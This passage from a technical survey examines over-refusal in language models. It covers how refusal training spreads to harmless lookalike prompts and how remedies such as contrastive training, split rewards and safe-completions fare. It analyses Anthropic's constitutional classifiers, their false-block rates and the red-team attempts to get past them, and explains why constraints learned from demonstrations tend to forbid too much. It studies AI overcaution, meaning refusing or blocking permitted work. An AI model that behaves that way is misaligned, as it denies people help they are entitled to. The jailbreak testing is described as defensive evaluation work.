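For example, suppose K is 1 between a harmful training prompt and itself, 0.8 between that prompt and a question about cutting jobs at a company, and 0.1 between that prompt and a question about hurricanes. A training step that makes the model one percentage point more likely to refuse the harmful prompt would then make it about 0.8 points more likely to refuse the question about jobs and 0.1 points more likely to refuse the one about hurricanes.

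The researchers measured the overlap on 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The overlap between the harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes started high and stayed high throughout fine-tuning, so ordinary training was not teaching the model to separate them. Refusals of both kinds rose together. By the end, the two larger models handled over 90% of harmful prompts safely, but refused more than 20% of the lookalikes.

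This account predicts where refusals will spread, but it does not explain what makes the model treat two prompts as similar. Almost any kind of generalisation would show up as gradient overlap.

**Wording picked up from harmful examples.** In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that the model learns to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests. One of their training examples asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The words "filing cabinet", "documents" and "explain the steps" are harmless, but training pairs them with a refusal too.

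To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from each training request. The filing cabinet example became a request to retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". They then had GPT-4o rewrite these cleaned requests to be less and less like the originals. The loosest version of the same example asked only how to obtain documents safely in an office. The model was a version of Llama 3 modified to stop it refusing.

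| Training | Cleaned requests refused | Loosest rewrites refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only | 100% | 96.4% |
| Refusals with 20% of the weight, harmless examples with 80% | 71.4% | 45.4% |

When training included harmless examples, refusals fell as the wording moved away from the harmful originals, as the similarity account predicts. But the refusal rate was still 45% for requests that had lost much of the original wording, so more than shared phrases must be involved. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless questions that the model refused were closer to the cleaned requests in its internal activity than the questions it answered, which the similarity account also predicts.

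A stock refusal hardly depends on the prompt. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in only about 1% of responses.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence about something unrelated. It learned both at about the same speed. Within roughly 100 steps, it gave the fixed response almost word for word, even to harmful prompts it had not seen in training. When trained on responses written for each prompt, the model never fell into repeating a single response. The two fixed responses also produced gradients of similar size, 58.6 and 54.4, compared with 7.3 for the responses written for each prompt.

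Zhang and colleagues studied why models forget their refusals, but their findings suggest how refusals could spread to harmless prompts. A model can learn to give a constant response by making that response more likely after every prompt, just as the collapsed anomaly detector could use a bias term to send every input to the same point. Only the harmless examples in the training data counteract this.

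These explanations are compatible, because gradient overlap describes how a refusal spreads from one prompt to another, and shared wording and a constant response are possible causes of that overlap. But they predict different results when someone changes one factor and keeps the others fixed.

If training on a constant response causes refusals to spread to harmless prompts, then refusals written for each prompt should spread less. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model in both ways and tested it on 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. It refused 9.2% after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on responses written for each prompt, a difference of one prompt. The responses written for each prompt did have a more lasting effect, since after further training on mathematics the model still refused 34.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 16.2% for the fixed refusals. So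 a constant response seems to affect how easily refusals are lost in later training more than how far they spread. However, 90% of the training data were ordinary instructions, and the result could be different with fewer harmless examples to limit the spread.

Safety training can also make a model refuse prompts that share no wording with the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on refusals together with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The model then refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems. These problems have little in common with burglary, so wording picked up from harmful examples can't easily explain the refusals.

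The model may have learned to tell the two training sets apart by style and refused whatever did not look like Alpaca. This would explain why refusals of the mathematics problems dropped to 0.99% when Xue and colleagues replaced Alpaca with just 248 harmless examples made from the harmful ones. The two sets then had similar wording and differed mainly in whether the request was harmful. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* were also trained on Alpaca and refusals but still answered most of the harmless lookalikes. Refusals made up only about 5% of their training examples, so the proportion of refusals probably matters too.

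A cleaner test of whether wording causes these refusals would be to translate harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones into another language. If the model refused them as often as the gradient overlap predicts, it would be responding to more than shared words.

### Harmless prompts with their own reward

To reduce over-refusal, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* added harmless prompts and scored the answers to them for helpfulness, while keeping the safety reward for harmful prompts. The researchers tried five mixtures, with between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. More harmful prompts made the model safer but also led to more refusals and shorter reasoning, so the developer still has to choose how much safety to trade for fewer refusals.

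Choosing the right harmless prompts for training can improve the tradeoff between safety and excessive refusal. When the training data included harmless prompts that look harmful, the model refused less on a separate test set without becoming less safe.

The researchers also tried scoring the responses to harmful prompts for helpfulness, instead of adding harmless prompts. This gave a similar tradeoff over a narrower range, so developers had less room to choose greater safety. Under supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on safety.

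### Teaching the model to tell lookalikes apart

If refusals spread because the model represents harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes similarly, one remedy is to train it to distinguish them before it learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a training stage for this before ordinary safety training. The stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes, and adjusts the model so that its internal activity at a chosen layer differs between the two groups and is similar within each. The pairs that are hardest to separate have the most influence on the adjustment. Later layers stay frozen during this stage.

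The table compares this with standard safety training, and with standard training plus the 250 lookalikes and suitable answers to them. Quality is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to the standard version's.

| Model | Training | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Harmful prompts handled safely | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | standard | 72% | 72% | 50.0% |
| | lookalikes with answers | 69% | 77% | 50.1% |
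| | separation stage | 83% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 34% | 95% | 50.0% |
| | lookalikes with answers | 53% | 95% | 49.9% |
| | separation stage | 71% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | standard | 59% | 93% | 50.0% |
| | lookalikes with answers | 59% | 91% | 49.7% |
| | separation stage | 85% | 91% | 46.0% |

On the two larger models, the separation stage greatly reduced over-refusal and lowered safety by one or two percentage points. Other abilities declined more. The judge preferred the standard version's answers more often than not, and Llama's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%. The separation stage also had a slight advantage in the comparison with the lookalikes because it used 500 additional harmful prompts, but its gains are probably too large for this to explain them.

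Xue and colleagues make a simpler change. They turn the harmful training requests into harmless ones, as in the filing cabinet example, and train the model to answer them. Training on 248 of these examples reduced over-refusal far more than training on 22,000 examples from Alpaca, but the model also answered more harmful requests.

| Training of the Llama 3 model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Ordinary user questions refused | Harmful requests not refused |
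|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 5.0% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning with Alpaca | 99.9% | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning with matched examples | 59.2% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 98.5% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with matched examples | 57.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% |

The matched examples reduced safety much more than the separation stage did. Under reinforcement learning, they tripled the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse. The model also still refused more than half of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. The paper's text describes refusals as falling below the untrained model's level after fine-tuning with the matched examples, but its results for this model show them above that level on every set of harmless prompts.

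The match has to be close. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites as the harmless examples, the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary user questions, about as many as with Alpaca. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have missed evasive answers that were worded differently.

### Opposite rewards for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that when models reason before answering, they often just confirm a decision they have already made, although they could use the reasoning to work out whether an alarming request is harmful. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open-weight models. The reasoning rarely explored a harmful response, and when it did, the final answer also tended to be more harmful.

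Their remedy is to reward a model both for considering harmful responses in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. The idea is that a model can better judge whether the harmful reading of a request is correct after working through it. On harmful prompts, the reward for the reasoning is its harm rating, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is one minus the answer's own harm rating. On harmless prompts, the reward is a helpfulness score.

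In early versions, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards together and applied the sum to the whole response. Answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. This carried over to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful and over-refusal got worse. When they stopped training on responses whose answers were already as safe as possible, the reasoning became less harmful instead, because a single combined score could not show the model which part of the response had earned it. The version that worked applied each reward only to its own part of the response.

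The final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for a model with a reward on the answer alone. This measure is less informative than it looks. It is the quadratic mean of the two rates,

√((s² + c²)/2),

where s is the safety rate and c is the share of harmless prompts the model answers. A model that refuses everything has s = 1 and c = 0, and scores 0.71. A model with both rates at 0.7 scores 0.70. A higher score is therefore compatible with more refusals, and a developer should compare the two rates separately.

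The method also has the model deliberately write harmful material in its reasoning, a drawback that neither rate measures. A company that would otherwise show the reasoning to users would have to filter or hide it.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how this can produce both kinds of error. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording, it refused. Either the full answer was a miss or the refusal was a false block, depending on whether the details were dangerous.

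For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method called safe-completions, which grades the response instead. On prompts that raise safety concerns, the reward is

r = h × s,

where s is a safety score between 0 and 1 that falls with the severity of any violation, and h is a helpfulness score between 0 and 1. A response can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why the model won't and offering safe alternatives. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges that a model can be safe by refusing everything. Under this reward, such a model would score badly.

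Suppose the responses to the fireworks question get the following scores.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that points to safety standards and manufacturers' data | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Full technical instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A reward for harmlessness alone would give the bare refusal the maximum score. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores gives the refusal a low reward and the full instructions zero, however helpful they are. But it also lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation, as the third row shows. Whether that is acceptable depends on how steeply the safety score falls as violations become more serious.

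Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training and giving both about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completions model was safer than the other on requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It did slightly worse mainly on malicious requests for help with illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe.

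They also had people compare the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completions model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The safe-completions model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. Reviewers found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

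In automatic grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a response that adds safety information without doing the task scores 2, so much of the gain could come from politer and more informative refusals. The gain was small on harmless prompts, where over-refusal occurs. The scores are averages over safe responses, and they can rise because the model refuses fewer harmless requests or because it answers the same ones better.

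## Refusal classifiers placed in front of deployed models

A company can also leave refusals to a separate classifier that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them. This criterion is easier to manage than refusals the model has learned, because the company can count the classifier's blocks separately from the model's refusals and can make the classifier stricter or looser by changing one number, without retraining the model.

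### How a classifier blocks an answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its model Claude from giving detailed help with weapons of mass destruction, even to people skilled at getting around its training. One classifier reads the request before Claude answers. A second reads the answer as Claude writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if this estimate exceeds a threshold.

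Checking an answer this often makes false blocks more likely, because a single high score stops the answer. If each of 500 tokens had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, the system would cut off about 5% of harmless answers of that length.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

The classifiers learn what to block from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The constitution for chemical weapons lists many harmless topics, such as school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. It also permits harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money, and leaves those to Claude's own training.

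A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover each rule, with both harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues add translated and reworded copies, along with harmless requests from contractors, and train the classifiers on the result. If a classifier blocks a harmless topic, they can add the topic to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. In early experiments this reduced false blocks.

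The classifiers worked best when they started from a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues suspect that a safety-trained model's over-refusal can carry over into a classifier built from it. For example, the classifier might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, even though this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

Some of the strictness comes from the rules themselves. The chemical-weapons classifiers are instructed to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. Even a classifier that followed its instructions perfectly would block a hobbyist who wants to practise an invented language. Better training can't fix this kind of false block, but anyone can find it by reading the instructions.

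### Setting the threshold

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers, discarded those that refused too much and, from the rest, chose the one that caught the most harmful test cases. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in conversations with several turns, and the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points.

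This method avoids the accidental strictness in the earlier threshold example, where a training set with half its examples harmful made the filter block 90% of harmless requests. The limits apply only to harmless requests, so the share of harmful examples in the data doesn't affect them.

It also changes what a better classifier achieves. Suppose the filter in that example may block at most 0.5% of harmless requests, which puts its threshold at 2.58. If harmful requests have a mean score of 2, it misses 72% of them. If better scoring raises the mean to 4, it misses about 8%, with the same false-block rate. This explains why including the synthetic harmless examples, which teach the classifiers what to allow, improved their resistance to attack by over 40%. The classifiers gave harmless requests lower scores, so Sharma and colleagues could lower the thresholds without exceeding the limits.

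### From 44% to 0.05%

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its designers had prioritized resistance to attack. In a test with cash rewards, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get around it. None found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A system that refused everything would have done even better on this test, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears.

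Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. When they covered the same subject matter as the prototype, the improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. They also let through fewer of the participants' recorded attacks than the prototype did. The comparison somewhat favours the newer version because the participants designed their attacks against the prototype, but it still suggests that most of the prototype's refusals added little safety.

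The best-known figure from 2025 is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without them, and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase amounts to 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The narrower subject may also explain part of the fall from 1.74%. In a public test in February 2025, one participant found a method that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

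The same classifiers blocked a much larger share of harmless chemistry requests than of traffic overall, so an average over all traffic is a poor measure of how often they block people who work near the forbidden subject.

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from the MMLU exam | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from WildChat users | 3.4% |
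| Graduate-level chemistry questions from the GPQA exam | 26.05% |

Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the exam questions at the same level of resistance to attack. This suggests that some of these false blocks happened because the classifiers were not good enough at chemistry.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a redesigned system flagged 0.05% of production queries during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is a share of queries, from classifiers that also cover biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. The comparison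 in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is closer to like for like.

| System | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

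Measured this way, refusals fell by about 32%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The refusal rates also depend partly on the researchers' choices. For example, they set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The clearest gains from the redesign are therefore lower compute use and greater resistance to attack, although the final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

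### What the redesign changed

The earlier system classified the request and the answer separately, while the new classifier evaluates them together and can use the request to interpret an ambiguous answer. Cunningham and colleagues introduced this to catch more harmful answers, but it probably helps with harmless ones too, since the refusal rate in production fell from 0.073% to 0.038% with thresholds set to the same WildChat rate.

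The two-stage design lets the system flag an exchange without refusing it. A first check that uses little compute reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In the final system, the first check sends on about 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so roughly 109 of every 110 flagged exchanges go through. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, so that stage can be very cautious without annoying users.

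The final system first uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity Claude already produces while writing. For suspicious exchanges, the system averages the probe's score with the second classifier's, with nearly equal weight. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so averaging the probe with a classifier can correct some mistakes that either would make alone.

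During training, Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single high score would not cause a harmless answer to be flagged, and they heavily penalised confident false alarms.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Better classifiers don't always lead to fewer false blocks, because a company may decide to block more. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers.

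When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It happened with most biology and chemistry requests, because Anthropic chose to release the model before the classifiers could separate harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely. Anthropic gave a few vetted organisations the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed.

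Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests it considers probably harmless. An attack that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only requests in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

The announcement followed an incident that fits the ratchet argument, because a single miss led to a stricter criterion. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it judged the behaviour to be routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it flags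 harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

In August Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but published no miss rate with the update, so readers can't weigh the 85% reduction against any increase in missed requests.

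Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. It defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. This excludes harmless requests inside the safety margin, which Anthropic intends to block and which the August announcement had counted as false positives. Anthropic had also widened the margin for cybersecurity. A fall in false positives under the system card's definition therefore need not mean that fewer harmless requests are blocked.

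Another safeguard limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, and at first users could not see when it applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. Users can't complain about a false block they don't notice, so hiding a safeguard removes one source of pressure to loosen it. After criticism, the company apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible, warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

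### Sessions, requests and test questions

The figures for these systems range from 0.03% to 35%, but they are shares of different things.

| Figure | Share of |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | traffic affected by Fable 5's limits on AI development (estimate) |
| 0.05% | production queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| under 5% | Fable 5 sessions |
| about 8% | tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
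| 9% | questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test |
| about 35% | tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks |

The last three come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5. A session contains many requests, so a session rate is usually higher than the request rate for the same classifier. Test questions are harder and more scientific than ordinary requests, so the 9% doesn't contradict the figure of under 5% or mean that ordinary users had 9% of their questions blocked.

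Fallback also complicates reporting how often a classifier intervenes. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that after a block, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and would trigger another block if sent to Fable 5 again. Suppose 100 people each make 20 requests in one session, and the classifier flags the fifth request in four of these sessions. That is 4% of sessions and 0.2% of requests. If those four conversations stay with the weaker model, it writes 64 of the 2,000 answers, or 3.2%, and a company could truthfully report any of these three percentages.

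The consequences of a block also vary. Anthropic's own apps switch to the weaker model automatically, but a developer who connects to Fable 5 through its programming interface gets a plain refusal unless the request specifies a fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with fallback answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The overall index therefore doesn't show that a biologist could be blocked much more often than an accountant.

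### How many blocked requests are harmful

Even a classifier with a low false-block rate can block mostly harmless requests, because harmful requests are rare. For illustration, the table assumes that 100 of every million requests are harmful and that the classifier catches 95 of them. It treats each published refusal figure as a false-block rate.

| False-block rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Blocked requests that are harmful |
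|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | about 440,000 | 95 | about 1 in 4,600 |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 95 | about 1 in 41 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | about 1 in 6 |

The 100 and the 95 are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. If only 20 requests in a million were harmful and the classifier caught 19, then with a false-block rate of 0.05%, about 1 in 27 blocked requests would be harmful. A company that suspended users after a single block would then mostly suspend people who had done nothing wrong.

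A classifier isn't necessarily too strict just because few of the requests it blocks are harmful. With a false-block rate of 0.38%, it wrongly blocks about 40 requests for each harmful one it catches. That is better than having no classifier if one miss does more harm than 40 false blocks, which is plausible for help with a chemical weapon but not for a rude joke. Falling back to a weaker model reduces the harm of a false block, since the user loses less than they would from a refusal.

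But being better than no classifier is a low standard. A slightly higher threshold might catch 94 harmful requests instead of 95 and block only 2,000 harmless ones instead of 3,800. The strict setting would then catch one more harmful request but block 1,800 more harmless ones, far more than its average of 40 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught.

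## Harm constraints learned from demonstrations

Anthropic's classifiers start from written rules. People also follow many rules that they would struggle to write down, such as how much room to leave a cyclist in the rain, and a program can try to learn these by watching people. But a demonstration shows only what somebody did, so the program has to work out which other actions are dangerous. Treating all of them as dangerous usually fits the demonstrations best.

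### Constrained decision problems and their inverse

In a constrained decision problem, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each step brings a reward and possibly a cost. The agent looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget. For a car, the reward might be time saved and the cost one unit for every second on the hard shoulder. With a budget of zero, the constraint is hard, and the car may never use the shoulder. A larger budget makes the constraint soft, so the car may use the shoulder occasionally.

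Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses a known reward and a record of safe demonstrations to find constraints that would lead a reward-seeking agent to behave as the demonstrator did. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. The simulator has no lion, so a program trained there takes the shorter bridge. The expert takes the longer one, so the program can infer that the shorter bridge is off limits, though not why.

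If the program didn't know the reward, it couldn't rule out that the expert took the longer bridge for the view. Even with a known reward, it could explain the detour by a penalty instead of a prohibition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference matters. Suppose the avoided route earns 10 and the expert's route earns 9. A penalty of 1.5 would explain the choice, because it lowers the avoided route's value to 8.5. But if the expert's route later drops to 8, an agent that learned the penalty will take the avoided route, while an agent that learned a prohibition will still avoid it.

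### Why the likelihood favours forbidding everything

Many of these methods use a maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator. It assumes that the demonstrator picks an allowed trajectory τ with a probability proportional to exp(r(τ)), where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Better trajectories are then more likely, and equally good ones are equally likely. If C is the set of things the constraint forbids, an allowed trajectory has probability

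P(τ | C) = exp(r(τ)) / Z(C),

and a forbidden one has probability zero. The normalising sum Z(C) adds up exp(r(τ)) over every trajectory that C allows, so that the probabilities sum to one. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood of the whole record is

P(record | C) = exp(r(τ₁) + … + r(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N,

as long as C allows all of them. If C forbids even one, the likelihood is zero.

The numerator depends only on the demonstrations and the reward, which the program takes as given, so changing C can raise the likelihood only by making Z(C) smaller. Every term in Z(C) is positive, so forbidding an undemonstrated trajectory always improves the fit by removing a term. The fit is best when C forbids every undemonstrated trajectory.

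Suppose ten equally quick routes lead from the careful driver's home to work, and the record contains one trip. With no constraint, the model gives the driver's route a probability of 1/10. Forbidding one other route raises this to 1/9, and forbidding all nine raises it to 1. The fit has improved tenfold, although the record contains no evidence that any of the nine routes is dangerous.

### What the record cannot settle

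A program that only requires the constraint to allow the demonstrations can fail in the opposite way, because a constraint that forbids nothing meets this requirement. So does one that is inactive in every state the car would reach. For example, a car with a top speed of 180 km/h vacuously satisfies a ban on driving at 500 km/h.

Each of the nine unused routes may be safe or forbidden, so 2⁹ = 512 possible constraints, including these extremes, are consistent with the driver's trip. Assuming the driver is perfectly rational doesn't narrow them down, because the ten routes are equally quick, so a rational driver could have chosen any of them.

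We can learn more from the record if the driver passed up a faster route. Suppose the driver's route takes 12 minutes, one other takes 10 and the remaining eight take 20. A rational driver in a hurry would take the 10-minute route if it were allowed, so it must be forbidden, which leaves 256 candidates. The driver had no reason to take the eight slow routes, so any of them could be safe or have a collapsed bridge.

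The likelihood partly reflects this difference. If each minute reduces the reward by one unit, the driver's route has a probability of 0.12 with no constraint and 0.997 once the program forbids the 10-minute route. Forbidding the eight slow routes as well raises it only to 1. The likelihood is still highest under the stricter constraint, but the size of each increase gives some indication of when to stop forbidding routes.

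### How large recovered constraints turn out to be

In their 2022 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested four methods on a seven-by-seven grid with four layouts of forbidden squares. Most of the methods learned to move much as the expert did, but in most settings the constraint they recovered was larger than the true one. Two of the methods penalised large constraints, and Liu and colleagues concluded that this had a limited effect. They published maps of the recovered constraints but did not count the extra squares, so the typical excess is unclear.

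Accurate imitation is therefore poor evidence that a program has learned a good constraint. A program that copies the expert's path never encounters the unnecessary prohibitions on either side of that path. These prohibitions start to matter when somebody gives the program a new starting point or destination.

The benchmark's highway test had a hidden speed limit of 40 metres per second. One method would look best on violation rate alone, because it broke the limit in 14% of runs, compared with 24% to 33% for the others. But its average reward before the first violation was −19.3, while the others averaged between −0.9 and 1.0, and its car left the road much more often. This method subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the learned constraint applies, so the poor driving may come from the penalties as well as from the constraint.

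### Minimal sets and size penalties

Scobee and Sastry's method, described earlier, adds prohibitions one at a time until the fit improves by less than a threshold. Each prohibition covers a single state, action or feature of the environment, and the method always picks the one that rules out the most likely undemonstrated behaviour. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded behaviour and the model's predictions. Unlike the likelihood, this doesn't change if the record just contains more copies of the same trips. In their experiments, a threshold of 0.1 gave a good balance.

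For a record with one trip, this divergence is minus the logarithm of that trip's probability. When the driver has passed up a 10-minute route, forbidding that route lowers the divergence by 2.12. Forbidding a slow route afterwards lowers it by less than 0.001, so the method correctly stops before forbidding the slow route.

With ten equally quick routes, the method forbids all but one. The first prohibition lowers the divergence by 0.105, just over the threshold, and each further one lowers it by more than the one before. More data would prevent this, because a driver choosing at random among the ten routes would have about a 95% chance of using all of them within 50 trips.

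Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It found the obstacle but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. A lower threshold might have caught the squares it missed, but could also have wrongly marked more squares as forbidden.

A program can also subtract a penalty, α, from the log-likelihood for each thing it forbids. With one trip and ten equal routes, forbidding the nine routes not taken raises the log-likelihood by 2.30 and incurs a penalty of 9α. The program therefore forbids all nine if α is below about 0.26 and none if it is above. No value of α makes it forbid only some of them, because each prohibition raises the log-likelihood more than the last. If three of the routes are really closed, the program can't identify them this way. But when the driver has passed up the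 10-minute route, any α between about 0.0004 and 2.1 leads the program to forbid that route alone. A size penalty therefore works well where the demonstrator gave up something valuable, and elsewhere it mostly determines whether the program errs towards strictness or permissiveness.

For problems with too many states to list, Anwar and colleagues train a neural network ζ that gives each state-action pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training raises ζ on the demonstrations and lowers it on trajectories that the program produces under the current constraint. A sparsity penalty proportional to |1 − ζ(τ)|, where ζ(τ) is the product of ζ along a trajectory τ, pushes ζ towards 1 so that the network forbids less.

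The researchers tested whether the learned constraint was useful to other robots. The full method and two comparison methods each learned from the same expert, a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of the region behind a line. One comparison method did as well as the full method on the original robot. The learned constraints were then given to a simple rolling robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With either comparison method, the new robots never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraint and had its run cut short whenever it entered the region. Only the full method's constraint allowed the new robots to perform at the expert's level.

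This is good evidence that the comparison methods had forbidden too much, but weaker evidence about the sparsity penalty, because the researchers' ablation studies removed other parts of the method. The penalty also applies only to trajectories that the expert or the program produces, so it does not directly discourage forbidding places that neither visits. This may be one reason why size penalties had so little effect in the benchmark.

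### Several tasks, and mixtures of safe behaviour

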